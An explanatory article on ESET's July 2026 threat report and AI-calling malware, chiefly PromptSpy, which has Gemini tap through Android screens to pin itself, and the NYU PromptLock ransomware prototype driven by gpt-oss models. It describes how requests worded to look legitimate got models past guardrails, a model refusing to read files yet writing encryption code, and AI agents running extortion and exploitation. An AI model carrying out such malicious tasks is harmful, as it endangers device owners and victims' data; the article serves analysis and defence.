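# ESET's July 2026 warning about malware that uses AI during attacks

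## What ESET reported in July 2026

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take control of a device against its owner's interest. Most malware follows instructions from people, either programmed in advance or sent by the attacker while it runs. On 8 July 2026 the Slovak security company ESET reported that some malware had started to take instructions from AI as well. Jiří Kropáč, who directs ESET's Threat Prevention Labs, wrote that "AI is also beginning to appear within malware itself" when introducing the company's latest half-yearly survey, the *ESET Threat Report H1 2026*. His example was PromptSpy, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns.

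Gemini is a large language model (LLM, or "model" for short), an AI system that produces text or code in response to written instructions. ESET starts its reporting year in December, so "H1 2026" means December 2025 to May 2026. The chapter on PromptSpy takes up three of the full report's 38 pages (ESET, 2026).

### The claim and its limits

ESET called PromptSpy "the first known Android malware to use generative AI in its execution flow". It specified "Android" because it had already announced PromptLock, an AI-driven program for other devices, in August 2025. PromptLock was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment for them. ESET specified "generative" because earlier Android malware had used older kinds of machine learning. When ESET first described PromptSpy, its researchers cited Android.Phantom, found by the security firm Dr.Web, which used image-recognition models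 to spot advertisements on the screen and click on them for fraudulent income. "In its execution flow" means that the malware uses AI while running on the victim's phone, so a program that was only written with a chatbot's help would not count.

Kropáč qualified the warning in the same paragraph. He described PromptSpy as "still rare" and said it illustrated the potential for more flexible threats in future. He added that guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, are "likely slowing down the adoption". ESET repeated the remark about guardrails in its press release the same day. On its web page for the report, ESET went slightly further and named guardrails as the likely reason its researchers had seen no other Android malware of this sort, but it offered no test of that explanation.

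ESET sells security products for phones, computers and company networks, so it has a commercial interest in people taking new threats seriously. Its announcement of the report also advertises a paid threat-intelligence service. That is a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "beginning". There is less reason to doubt the report's account of how common PromptSpy is, because ESET disclosed only one detection worldwide up to the time of writing, even though leaving that out would have made its headline example more alarming.

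### Three things that "AI malware" can mean

ESET's July 2026 warning was about malware that sends requests to an AI model while it runs and acts on the answers. News about AI and malware often groups this with attackers using a model to write malware or putting an AI system in charge of a break-in, though the three have little in common.

ESET said in the full report that writing malware with AI help "is not unusual anymore" and gave an Android example from April 2026, a new version of the malware NGate hidden in a doctored payment app. Its code still contained emoji of the kind that language models often include in their output. Some tools linked to the ransomware gang Warlock also show signs of AI-written code. TrendAI (2026), part of the security company Trend Micro, reported that hacking groups aligned with China built malware step by step through "vibe coding", where a person describes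 a program in plain language and a model writes it. Malware written in these ways can run on a victim's device without contacting a model, and a security program that scans the device can treat it as an ordinary malicious file.

Attackers have more recently begun running operations with AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as executing commands or browsing the web. TrendAI described a case from the first half of 2026 in which an agent explored a target's network and moved from machine to machine on its own. In such cases, the model operates from outside, and any malware it plants may be conventional.

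Malware that calls a model differs from both because the malicious program on the victim's device depends on the model's answers. The program sends a prompt (the written instruction to the model) and waits for a reply. To use a provider's model over the internet, it also needs an API key, a credential that identifies who is making the request. Lukáš Štefanko, the ESET researcher who discovered PromptSpy, said in the report that having a model write malware is "basically a one-time task", since the model has to comply only once. He contrasted this with malware that relies on a model, which needs the model to comply every time it runs and can stop working when the provider updates the model.

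The categories can overlap. PromptLock called a model to write malicious scripts, but it still belongs with PromptSpy because the model wrote them while the malware was running.

### A finding from February

ESET had announced PromptSpy almost five months before the July report. On 13 January 2026, three samples of an unfamiliar Android program, which ESET later named VNCSpy, were uploaded from Hong Kong to VirusTotal, a public service where anyone can submit suspicious files for checking. On 10 February, somebody in Argentina uploaded four samples of PromptSpy, a more advanced program that was built on VNCSpy and added calls to Gemini. ESET published its analysis and a press release on 19 February, and news outlets covered it then, including Computer Weekly in *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI*.

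An upload to VirusTotal shows only that somebody had the file, and the uploader could be a victim, a researcher or the malware's author checking whether antivirus programs recognise it. To judge whether malware is spreading, security companies look at their telemetry, the detection data from devices running their products. ESET's telemetry comes from its software for computers, phones and cloud services, and the company may add data from other security firms and from honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers) to its analyses.

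ESET's telemetry also misses phones without an ESET product, and a detection is not the same as a victim. Ondrej Kubovič, a security awareness specialist at ESET, says in Teraz.sk's *Eset* (2026), a Slovak news agency's article on the July report, that not every detection is a real attack.

In February, ESET's telemetry contained no trace of PromptSpy, so ESET said it might be a proof of concept, a program built to show that something can be done rather than to attack real victims. But ESET did not rule out that it was meant for real attacks, because PromptSpy had its own distribution website and posed as an app from the bank JPMorgan Chase, apparently for people in Argentina.

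The July chapter mostly condenses the February analysis but adds later developments. The only detection came from Ukraine on 22 February, three days after ESET went public, although the fake bank app seemed to be aimed at Argentinians. ESET also passed on findings that Google's threat-intelligence group published in May. According to Google, PromptSpy's designers meant its AI component to do more than the one job ESET had described, and the attackers could replace parts of the malware, including its Gemini API keys, while it was running.

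ESET also wrote that it had "not seen any other Android threats integrate GenAI into their execution flows" since discovering PromptSpy. That was out of date by 18 September, when Fadilpašić (2026), in *New Android malware can deploy AI to automate device control*, reported on RatHat, another Android program that can use AI to operate the phone.

So the July statement restated a known finding, and ESET's language had, if anything, become more restrained. In the release for its previous half-yearly report, covering June to November 2025, ESET said that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" and that the few known cases signalled "a new era of threats", as reproduced in Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats*. The February analysis of PromptSpy concluded that Android malware was "beginning to evolve in a sinister way". In July, ESET's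 wording was "beginning to appear" and "still rare".

Readers of the July coverage could easily have missed that PromptSpy dated from February. *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026), published the day after the report, listed PromptSpy among the report's findings without giving the date. *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (Help Net Security, 2026) also omitted the date but mentioned the single detection.

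### The rest of the report

Most of the report covers threats other than malware that calls a model. Its longest discussion of AI is about "skills", small add-ons that tell an AI agent how to do a particular task and which tools to use. ESET scanned nearly 900,000 of them and judged more than 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious. The number of malicious skills rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, but the number scanned rose about fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from roughly 1% to a third of a percent. The report also covers ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades people to run a harmful command themselves. ESET's detections of it grew by 108% compared with the previous half-year. Phishing emails that hide their links in QR codes reached a record of around 100,000 detections a month, and made up 11% of all the phishing emails ESET caught. ESET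 also counted more than 100 tools that ransomware criminals use to switch off security software before an attack, while outside firms found that fewer ransomware victims were paying.

ESET detected PromptSpy only once in the first half of 2026, compared with about 100,000 detections a month for QR-code phishing alone. ESET's Android detections as a whole fell by 15% from the previous half-year. These counts show what ESET's customers encountered in that period, but they are a poor guide to how much a new technique will matter later, since everything new starts from a low number. Consistent with the counts, Kropáč wrote that attackers were quickly adapting established techniques to new platforms and user habits "rather than relying on entirely new methods and tools".

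Press coverage gave PromptSpy similarly little space. Help Net Security led with the malicious skills and gave PromptSpy one paragraph, Lagonsin's headline was about AI abuse and QR codes, and the Teraz.sk article of 21 July didn't mention PromptSpy.

ESET does not appear to have changed its position since July. In early December 2026, the newest item on its list of reports was a study of state-backed hacking groups, so the H1 report still appears to be the latest in its series. *Inteligența artificială schimbă fraudele online* (Ion, 2026) covered a newer ESET analysis for Romanian readers on 8 November, and the company's examples of AI inside malware were again PromptLock and PromptSpy.

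## PromptSpy, the Android program behind the warning

PromptSpy is a remote access trojan, a program that poses as something harmless and lets an attacker control the device remotely. In July ESET called it "rather typical" of that class, apart from its use of Gemini. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from two analyses of its code, ESET's from February and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) from May. They largely agree on what PromptSpy can do to a phone, but differ on how much its developers meant the AI part to do.

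### VNCSpy and PromptSpy

VNCSpy, the simpler program uploaded from Hong Kong, is named after Virtual Network Computing (VNC). Infosecurity Magazine's *Android Malware Hijacks Google Gemini to Stay Hidden* (2026) describes VNC as screen-sharing technology for controlling another computer remotely. Legitimate support software often works this way. VNCSpy is a malicious app that uses VNC to let its operators watch a phone's screen and control the phone remotely.

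VNCSpy shows what the malware could do before its developers added AI. Each of the four PromptSpy files from Argentina was a "dropper", a program that puts another program on the device, with PromptSpy packed inside.

### What the victim sees

To a victim, PromptSpy would have first looked like a banking app named MorganArg, probably short for "Morgan Argentina", with an icon that resembled Chase's. The app came from its own website and never appeared on Google Play. When opened, it loaded a web page that imitated a bank's site and urged the user to install an update, which was actually PromptSpy. Android requires the user's consent before one app can install another, so the victim would have had to grant that permission and then install the "update" by hand.

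The download site and the fake bank page had gone offline before ESET's analysis, and the researchers saw what the page looked like only because Google had stored a copy. They also found a related app with the same fake page, name and icon. Its developer had signed it with the same digital certificate as the dropper, which is good evidence that the same people made both. This app contacted a server for a download link and presented the download to the user, in Spanish, as an update. The server no longer responded, so the researchers couldn't see where the link led, but they strongly suspect that it led to PromptSpy. If so, some victims would have seen two fake updates in a row.

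Once installed, PromptSpy requested access to the Accessibility Service, an Android feature that lets an app read what other apps display and press their buttons. The feature is meant for users with disabilities, such as blind people who use screen readers, but the same access is useful to criminals.

PromptSpy relies on the Accessibility Service for nearly everything it does. It uses the service to collect the screen description it sends to Gemini and to perform the taps Gemini specifies. The remote operators need the service to control the phone, and the malware also uses it to stop the user from uninstalling the app.

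PromptSpy deceives its victims by ordinary means, without using Gemini. A person has to download an app from an unfamiliar website, let it install a second app and then grant control of the screen. Refusing any of these requests would stop PromptSpy before it could use Gemini.

### What the operators gain

With Accessibility access, the operators could see the screen live and tap, swipe and type as if they were holding the phone. PromptSpy also intercepts the PIN or password used to unlock the phone, or records the screen as video if the owner draws a pattern instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware can replay a captured PIN or pattern to get back into the phone.

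PromptSpy also sends its operators a list of installed apps, reports which app is open and takes screenshots on demand. For apps the operators choose, it records the screen and the user's gestures, which could include somebody logging in to a bank. It encrypts all of this data and sends it to a command-and-control server, the attacker's computer that sends commands to malware and receives stolen data.

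When the user tries to uninstall PromptSpy or withdraw its Accessibility access, the malware covers the relevant buttons with transparent rectangles, so that tapping "Uninstall" does nothing. PromptSpy's developers had left in a debugging option that colours the rectangles, and ESET switched it on to show where they were.

None of these functions needs AI. VNCSpy already had the remote control, and in February ESET described that part of PromptSpy as its main purpose and as "non GenAI-assisted". Google Threat Intelligence Group, by contrast, gives PromptSpy as a primary example of "autonomous attack orchestration". It also appears to count the replaying of lock codes among PromptSpy's "AI-enabled capabilities", although nothing in its description of the replay involves a model. The VNC module is meant to let a person operate the phone, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that runs without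 human supervision.

### The one job given to Gemini

PromptSpy uses Gemini to pin itself in the recent-apps list, the Android screen that shows recently used apps and lets the user swipe to close them. Many phones let the user lock an app into this list, usually with a padlock icon, so that a swipe or the phone's automatic cleanup can't easily close it. Pinning is a form of persistence, the term for how malware stays active after the user closes it or restarts the device. ESET believes that PromptSpy pins itself before its operators connect, so that the phone doesn't shut it down.

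The process runs behind a loading screen. PromptSpy opens the recent-apps list and sends Gemini a description of each item's text, type and position. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap, and the position where it should happen. PromptSpy carries out the action and sends a description of the updated screen. It keeps the earlier exchanges so that Gemini can track a task that takes several taps. The cycle ends when Gemini reports that the app is pinned.

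A person can pin an app in seconds, but a conventional program may struggle. Android malware usually follows instructions prepared in advance, such as a tap at a fixed position or on a button with a known label. The way to pin an app differs between phone makers, and menus change between Android versions, so a tap that works on one phone can miss on the next. The malware's developers would need separate instructions for each design. Gemini can instead read the labels on whatever screen it receives and choose the right one. This is why ESET wrote that AI lets attackers adapt to "more or less any device, layout, or OS version".

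This is a judgement about the design. ESET published part of an exchange with Gemini and pictures of the app with and without its padlock, but it gave no figures for how often the method succeeds or how many kinds of phone it works on. The method would not work on a phone whose recent-apps list has no lock.

The AI-assisted pinning makes PromptSpy harder to shut down by accident, but the malware has other ways to keep running. ESET's analysis lists two conventional ones. The malware starts when the phone does, and it runs as a "foreground" service, a type of process that Android is less likely to close. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators can also relaunch it on an idle phone through Firebase Cloud Messaging, a Google service that app makers use to send notifications. Neither company says whether the rest of the program keeps running if Gemini never confirms the pinning.

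Google Threat Intelligence Group showed that PromptSpy sends its requests over the internet to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. It uses an API key, much as a legitimate app would, and can receive the key from the operators' server. Some of the early coverage was misleading about Gemini's role. Computer Weekly wrote that PromptSpy used the "onboard" Gemini service, which wrongly suggests that it had taken over an assistant on the victim's phone. An Infosecurity Magazine headline said the malware hijacks Gemini "to Stay Hidden", but pinning keeps an app running and leaves it visible in the recent-apps list, marked with a padlock.

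The two analyses differ most on whether the AI component could do other tasks. According to ESET, the developers hardcoded the model and the prompt, so nobody can change them afterwards. Google Threat Intelligence Group agreed that the main prompt is fixed but noticed that a separate part of the program adds the goal of pinning the app. From this the group inferred that the developers probably built the AI component for several kinds of task, including ones that respond to what the user is doing.

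The inference is reasonable, since a program with only one goal has little need to store it separately, although some programmers would do so out of habit. The group did not publish a second goal or report seeing PromptSpy pursue one. The design seems to leave room for other goals, but pinning is the only use of Gemini that either company has documented.

### Who made it, and whether anyone used it

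ESET found debugging notes in simplified Chinese in PromptSpy's code, along with a disabled function that turns Android's numeric codes for accessibility events into Chinese explanations. From this, the company concluded with "medium confidence" that PromptSpy's developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment. The upload of VNCSpy from Hong Kong is consistent with that conclusion but is weak evidence for it.

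The language of the notes is evidence about who wrote the program, but criminals buy and copy each other's malware, so somebody else may have planned to use it. Neither company has attributed PromptSpy to a named group or a government. ESET thought the motive was financial and the targets were mainly in Argentina, because of the app's name, the Spanish text and the fake bank.

It is much less clear whether PromptSpy ever reached those targets. It did not appear in ESET's telemetry in February, and its leftover debugging features would fit a proof of concept, though criminals also release untidy code.

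The evidence that somebody was preparing a real fraud is stronger. VirusTotal's data linked all four droppers to the download site, so the site must have worked at some point. ESET says the site first appeared on 13 January, the day after the fake bank page and four weeks before the files arrived from Argentina. A person who only wanted to show that malware can use Gemini would hardly need an imitation bank, a download site and a second app in Spanish. Google Threat Intelligence Group also took the replaceable server addresses and API keys as a sign that the developers expected defenders to try to block them, which would be odd in a demonstration. None of this shows that anybody fell for the fake app.

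As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed PromptSpy infection. ESET had published digital fingerprints of the files, which other researchers can use to find copies, before the single detection in Ukraine, so the detection may have come from somebody studying the malware. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that Google had disabled "the assets associated with this activity", but did not say what they were or mention any victims.

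This uncertainty can disappear when a database records the case. The OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI-related harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. The entry classes PromptSpy as an "AI Incident" rather than the milder "hazard", on the grounds that its use leads directly to harm. Yet it calls PromptSpy a proof of concept "with limited evidence of deployment". "Hazard" would be the better label, because nobody has identified a victim. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but anyone who counts them to measure AI-related crime would count PromptSpy as a case in which people came to harm.

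### Android.Phantom and the claim to be first

Most of what is known about Android.Phantom, the earlier malware that used machine learning, comes from Doctor Web's *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps* (2025). The article is dated 21 January 2025, but the year looks like a mistake, because Paganini's *Machine learning–powered Android Trojans bypass script-based Ad Click detection* (2026) reported the discovery as new on 22 January 2026, and ESET called it recent a month later.

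One program in the Android.Phantom family opens web pages in a browser window hidden from the user. For certain types of advertisement, it takes screenshots and uses a machine-learning model to find the parts to tap. The attackers can also switch to a mode where they watch the hidden browser by live video and do the tapping and typing themselves. Other members of the family use no machine learning and follow prewritten scripts.

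Like PromptSpy, Android.Phantom uses a model to find the right place to tap on screens that vary too much for a fixed script. Its model only recognises the relevant parts of an advertisement in an image, whereas PromptSpy uses Gemini, a general model that can take a goal in ordinary language and work out a series of actions to reach it. Android.Phantom also downloads its model and runs it on the phone, while PromptSpy has to reach Google's servers each time it needs an answer.

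The claim that PromptSpy was the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running still holds after this comparison. RatHat, the AI-navigating program described in September in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026), doesn't contradict it either, because RatHat came later. But ESET titled its July chapter "PromptSpy: The first AI-powered Android malware", which is wrong without the word "generative" because machine learning is also a kind of AI by any usual definition.

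The older technique also seems to have spread much further. Doctor Web named six infected games in GetApps, the app store of the phone maker Xiaomi, with more than 155,000 downloads in total. The games were clean until their developer added the malware through updates in late September, so some people may have downloaded them earlier and never received it. Android.Phantom also appeared in altered versions of Spotify and other streaming apps, including one offered in a Telegram channel with 54,400 subscribers. On Moddroid, a site for modified Android apps, 16 of the 20 "Editor's Choice" apps contained it. Downloads and subscribers are not confirmed infections, but these numbers are far larger than PromptSpy's single detection.

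### Protection and removal

ESET shared its findings with Google, although PromptSpy had never been on Google Play. Google Play Protect, the malware scanner that comes with Google's services on Android phones, now guards against known versions of the program and is on by default. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed this and said Google's detection at the time had found no apps containing PromptSpy in the store. A scanner can still miss an altered version that is new to the scanner's makers, and Android phones without Google's services don't have Play Protect. Users can also protect themselves by refusing the requests. A bank's app has little reason to install a second app from outside the official store.

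PromptSpy's invisible rectangles make it hard to uninstall in the usual way. ESET says the only way to remove it is to restart the phone in Safe Mode, which switches off all apps that didn't come with the phone. On most phones, the user holds down the power button, then presses and holds "Power off" and confirms the restart, though this too differs between manufacturers. The user can then find MorganArg in the list of apps in the phone's settings and uninstall it normally. The operators would still have anything they had already recorded, so the owner would still need to change the phone's lock code and any passwords they had typed while PromptSpy was running.

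## PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

In its July 2026 report, ESET wrote that it had discovered PromptSpy shortly after "the first AI-powered ransomware in 2025", which was PromptLock. Researchers at New York University (NYU) had created PromptLock to find out whether such an attack was possible, but ESET didn't know this when it announced its discovery.

### A find on VirusTotal

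Anton Cherepanov, a malware researcher at ESET, said in an interview with the company that he came across PromptLock while checking new uploads to VirusTotal, which is part of his daily work. The program contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run without OpenAI's involvement. PromptLock sent the prompts to the model and ran the code it wrote in reply. In late August 2025, ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware and listed seven files, four for Linux and three for Windows.

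ESET had seen no attacks or victims. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the company knew only that somebody in the United States had uploaded the program. ESET wrote in its post that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. One clue was that the bitcoin address in its code belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so any ransom sent there would not have reached the attacker.

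ESET's public statements varied in tone. In its press release of 27 August 2025, ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept but added that "the threat it represents is very real". Cherepanov told The Stack, in *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*, that the current version "does not pose a serious threat". Some reporters went further than ESET. Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, described the discovery as "in the wild", the security industry's phrase for malware circulating among real targets.

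The NYU researchers then contacted ESET, which noted in a 3 September update to its post that their prototype "closely resembles" the files from VirusTotal. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the team's paper, told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded the program during final testing. The team had not clearly marked it as academic, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

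ESET later wrote that the prototype "matched" its sample. However, ESET thought the program's data-destruction function was unfinished, while the NYU study reports that it worked in nearly every test. The uploaded files may have been an earlier version.

### What the researchers built

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could replace the human operator of a ransomware attack. Their program contained prompts and ran the code the model wrote in response. The model surveyed the computer, picked out files that seemed valuable and chose whether to copy them to the attacker, encrypt them or destroy them. It then wrote the code to do so and a ransom note. If the code failed, the program sent the error to the model, which tried again without human help.

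The team tested this on a simulated Windows PC, a simulated Linux company server, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones the researchers had planted, such as tax returns, passwords or safety settings. The model ran on a separate server on the same network.

The researchers compared gpt-oss-20b with a larger model from the same family, gpt-oss-120b. They report 30 runs in total, ten on each kind of machine, but their percentages imply 30 runs for each model.

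Every test began on a machine that the attacker had already infected. The study left out how ransomware gets in, spreads to other machines, gains administrator rights or avoids security software. ESET has counted more than 100 tools for switching off security software, which suggests that real gangs put a lot of work into these steps.

### How often it worked

The table gives the share of runs in which each task succeeded, as Raz and colleagues reported it. For tasks performed on all three machines, it gives the range from lowest to highest.

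| Task | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the computer | 100% | 90–100% |
| List the user's files | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out the sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| Read their contents | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Choose what to do with them | 100% | 100% |
| Copy them out (personal computer) | 70% | 50% |
| Encrypt them (company server) | 90% | 80% |
| Destroy them (controller) | 100% | 90% |
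| Write a ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The success rates for picking out sensitive files are hard to accept as they stand. The paper defines success as finding all ten planted files, but it also reports that the larger model found only 69% of them on average and the smaller one 63%. On the controller, these shares fell to 48% and 38%. The success rates may only reflect whether the model produced a usable list, so the shares of files found are the better guide. A typical run missed three or four of the ten files, but an attacker would still have plenty to hold for ransom.

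iTnews reported that the models correctly flagged "63 to 96 percent of sensitive files". That range seems to mix two measures. The 96% is the larger model's average success in copying, encrypting or destroying files it had already selected.

The two models differed more in encryption than the table suggests. The larger model always wrote a correct version of the intended cipher, while the smaller one, which was named in the PromptLock files ESET found, did so in only one of the eight runs in which its code encrypted the files. The researchers say that an attacker could usually work around these errors when decrypting, but that in rare cases nobody could recover the files. That would be a problem for criminals, because victims have less reason to pay a gang that can't restore their data.

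The larger model scored low on reading files mostly because it often refused to open private documents, citing its rules. The smaller model rarely refused. But the refusals didn't stop the attack. In one run that the researchers followed closely, the larger model refused to read the files and then wrote the code that encrypted nine of the ten. Its refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

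ESET later suggested that guardrails are slowing the adoption of such malware. In this experiment, the guardrails blocked one task and let most of the others through. The researchers say they used no jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's guardrails), although they worded each request to look legitimate. ESET, in its report on the second half of 2025, treated such wording as a way around the guardrails. The researchers and ESET differ mainly on how much trickery counts as a jailbreak.

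### The 70-cent attack

A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge for use. Raz and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $0.70 at the prices for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. News coverage repeated the figure, but the researchers never ran the attack on GPT-5. They had avoided commercial services partly because providers block requests related to ransomware and suspend the accounts behind them.

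They also wrote that smaller open-weight models could bring the cost down to zero. That is true of the fee but leaves out the cost of the hardware. Their server had 500 GB of memory and two data-centre graphics processors, though Raz told CyberScoop that the team had rented ordinary equipment.

Even with hardware included, computing would be a small expense for a successful gang. ESET's July 2026 report cites a median ransom payment of nearly $60,000 in 2025. The researchers argue that the larger saving would be in skilled labour, which could make smaller victims worth attacking. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it left out breaking in and getting past security software.

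### Telling research from crime

The study is good evidence that a model can carry out the later stages of a ransomware attack on a prepared machine in a laboratory. It does not show whether criminals were doing the same, and NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* states that the program won't work outside the lab. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) labels the case a "hazard" because nobody came to harm.

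Raz and colleagues wrote that they had released no usable ransomware samples. Yet their program was on VirusTotal, where paying customers can search other people's uploads. Their statement is accurate if the program does nothing outside the lab, but an analyst who found the files had no way of knowing about that limit.

PromptLock's Nakamoto address and apparently unfinished function suggested an experiment, but a criminal's early draft could have contained the same placeholders. A note in the file saying that it came from NYU would have helped ESET, though criminals could write such a note too. Reliable evidence has to come from outside the file, such as from a victim, a pattern of detections or a maker who comes forward. PromptLock's makers came forward within about a week of ESET's announcement, but nobody has done so for PromptSpy, which is one reason its status is still uncertain.

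ESET judged from the start that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept, but did not know who had made it. Raz argued in iTnews that the mistaken alarm showed such systems "are sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". This overstates the role of the program's sophistication, because a much cruder program without a label could have caused the same confusion.

### Was ESET right to publish?

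In a correction, ESET said the news from NYU supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It still called the files the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is fair if "ransomware" means a kind of program, regardless of who writes it.

ESET also had a good reason not to wait, because if criminals had made PromptLock, a delay would have given them more time to use it. ESET published digital fingerprints of the files as well, which mattered because, according to Raz, every major antivirus product had missed the program when his team uploaded it.

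Raz told CyberScoop that leaving the file on VirusTotal was "a stroke of luck", because people had started to discuss defences. He added that presenting it as "in the wild" had "really made coverage widespread".

In the Tom's Hardware article *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, Nathaniel Mott wrote that academics demonstrating a technique are very different from criminals using it. He wondered whether the security industry's promises about AI hacking would turn out to be "AI boosterism". He also wrote that ESET had claimed to find the program in the wild, although ESET's post said it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks.

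The complaint is unfair to the content of ESET's post but reasonable about its emphasis. ESET put "first" and "AI-powered ransomware" in its headline, and many readers probably remembered those words better than the caveat below them. Some outlets corrected their coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine, which added an update on the program's academic origin. Digital Watch's *Ransomware 3.0 raises alarm over AI-generated cyber threats* explained that people had mistaken a lab prototype for live malware. But after ESET's next half-yearly report, the same outlet published *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, which gave PromptLock as an example of an active threat.

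But Mott was too dismissive if he doubted AI-assisted extortion in general. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* cited an August 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic about a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks, steal data and write extortion notes, with some demands above $500,000. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, according to CyberScoop. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent, according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*. In both cases the attacker used an AI agent to run the operation, so neither is evidence that criminals had adopted PromptLock's design.

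### How ESET describes PromptLock now

The main text of ESET's report on the second half of 2025 named the NYU team behind PromptLock and classed the program as experimental. But the foreword, as reproduced on ESET's web page for the report, presents PromptLock as the leading example of AI-powered malware having "moved from theory to reality" and doesn't mention a university.

Neither the foreword nor the PromptSpy chapter of the July 2026 report mentions NYU. Both call PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware", omitting the word "known" that ESET had used in 2025. The chapter links to the original post, which has the correction at the top, so readers who follow the link will learn where the program came from. Those who read only the foreword could easily conclude that criminals had built AI-powered ransomware in 2025 and then moved on to phones.

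## Three views of how much such malware matters

Researchers have found few programs that call an AI model, and they mostly agree on what each one does. They disagree about how much the programs matter. ESET considers them rare but expects more flexible malware to follow. Google's threat-intelligence group and Cisco's security research arm, Talos, think a new stage has already begun. A third group, whose best-known member is the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins, thinks the samples are poor and that alarm about them distracts from defences that work.

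### Rare, but a sign of more flexible malware

ESET has always described Gemini's role in PromptSpy as small. In February it wrote that generative AI appeared in only "a relatively minor part of PromptSpy's code", but argued that the resulting adaptability could "greatly expand the pool of potential victims".

ESET's February analysis was much more dramatic than its July report. In the title, ESET announced an "era" of Android threats using generative AI, and in the conclusion it wrote that PromptSpy showed "how quickly attackers are beginning to misuse AI tools". By July, ESET wrote only of "the potential for increased flexibility in future threats".

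ESET gave no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that there had been only one detection in five months and no imitators on Android. ESET also wrote the first text to announce a discovery and the second to survey half a year of threats.

The most specific forecast in the July report comes from ESET's Lukáš Štefanko, who could see two kinds of tool becoming more attractive to criminals. One would use generative AI to get past security products. The other, a "thin client", would carry little malicious code itself, adapt to the device and download the rest. PromptSpy is neither kind, so Štefanko expected criminals to use AI in malware for purposes other than PromptSpy's.

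ESET's position is the mildest of the three. It is also the hardest to refute, because ESET gives no date for the threats it expects. If nothing more appears for years, ESET can still say that guardrails are holding criminals back. The position also suits ESET's business, since a small but growing danger gives customers a good reason to subscribe to its threat intelligence.

### Google and Talos: a new stage has begun

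Ordinary malware contains its own instructions, so an analyst who takes the file apart can usually work out what it will do on the next victim's device and write a detection for it. Google and Talos argue that this becomes harder when malware uses an AI model to decide what to do. The file may then contain only a request to the model, and the model's output can differ each time the program runs.

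Google Threat Intelligence Group first made this case on 5 November 2025. It wrote that attackers had gone beyond using AI to be more productive and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", which it called "a new operational phase of AI abuse". *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) described five programs from Google's report, including PromptLock. Google's best evidence of real use was PromptSteal, which it had seen a Russian state-backed group use against Ukraine.

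Google's publications that day differed in tone. In a short post on the company blog, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations", a weaker claim than saying they had deployed malware. John Hultquist, the threat-intelligence group's chief analyst, took a middle position, telling O'Flaherty that most of the activity was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", and that it would soon be practical.

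Google Threat Intelligence Group has published at least four updates since then, describing the threat in stronger terms in some than in others. In February 2026, it wrote of "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept". In May, it described a transition to "industrial-scale application of generative models" and argued that malware such as PromptSpy lets attackers pass operational work to AI, so that they can do more of it and adapt as they go.

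The September update was more restrained. The group had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets and described "a gradual maturation of tradecraft", according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its latest update "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

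The cases behind the last two updates are serious. In one, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and a team of agents to steal thousands of login credentials from third parties in under six hours. The November findings, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, include agents that compare a program before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and build an attack on it. Researchers also found one framework that could analyse and exploit flaws with no human involved, and linked it to activity against French websites.

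These cases support the broad claim that attackers are letting models make decisions. But the agents work from outside the victim's device, so the cases are much weaker evidence that programs like PromptSpy will spread.

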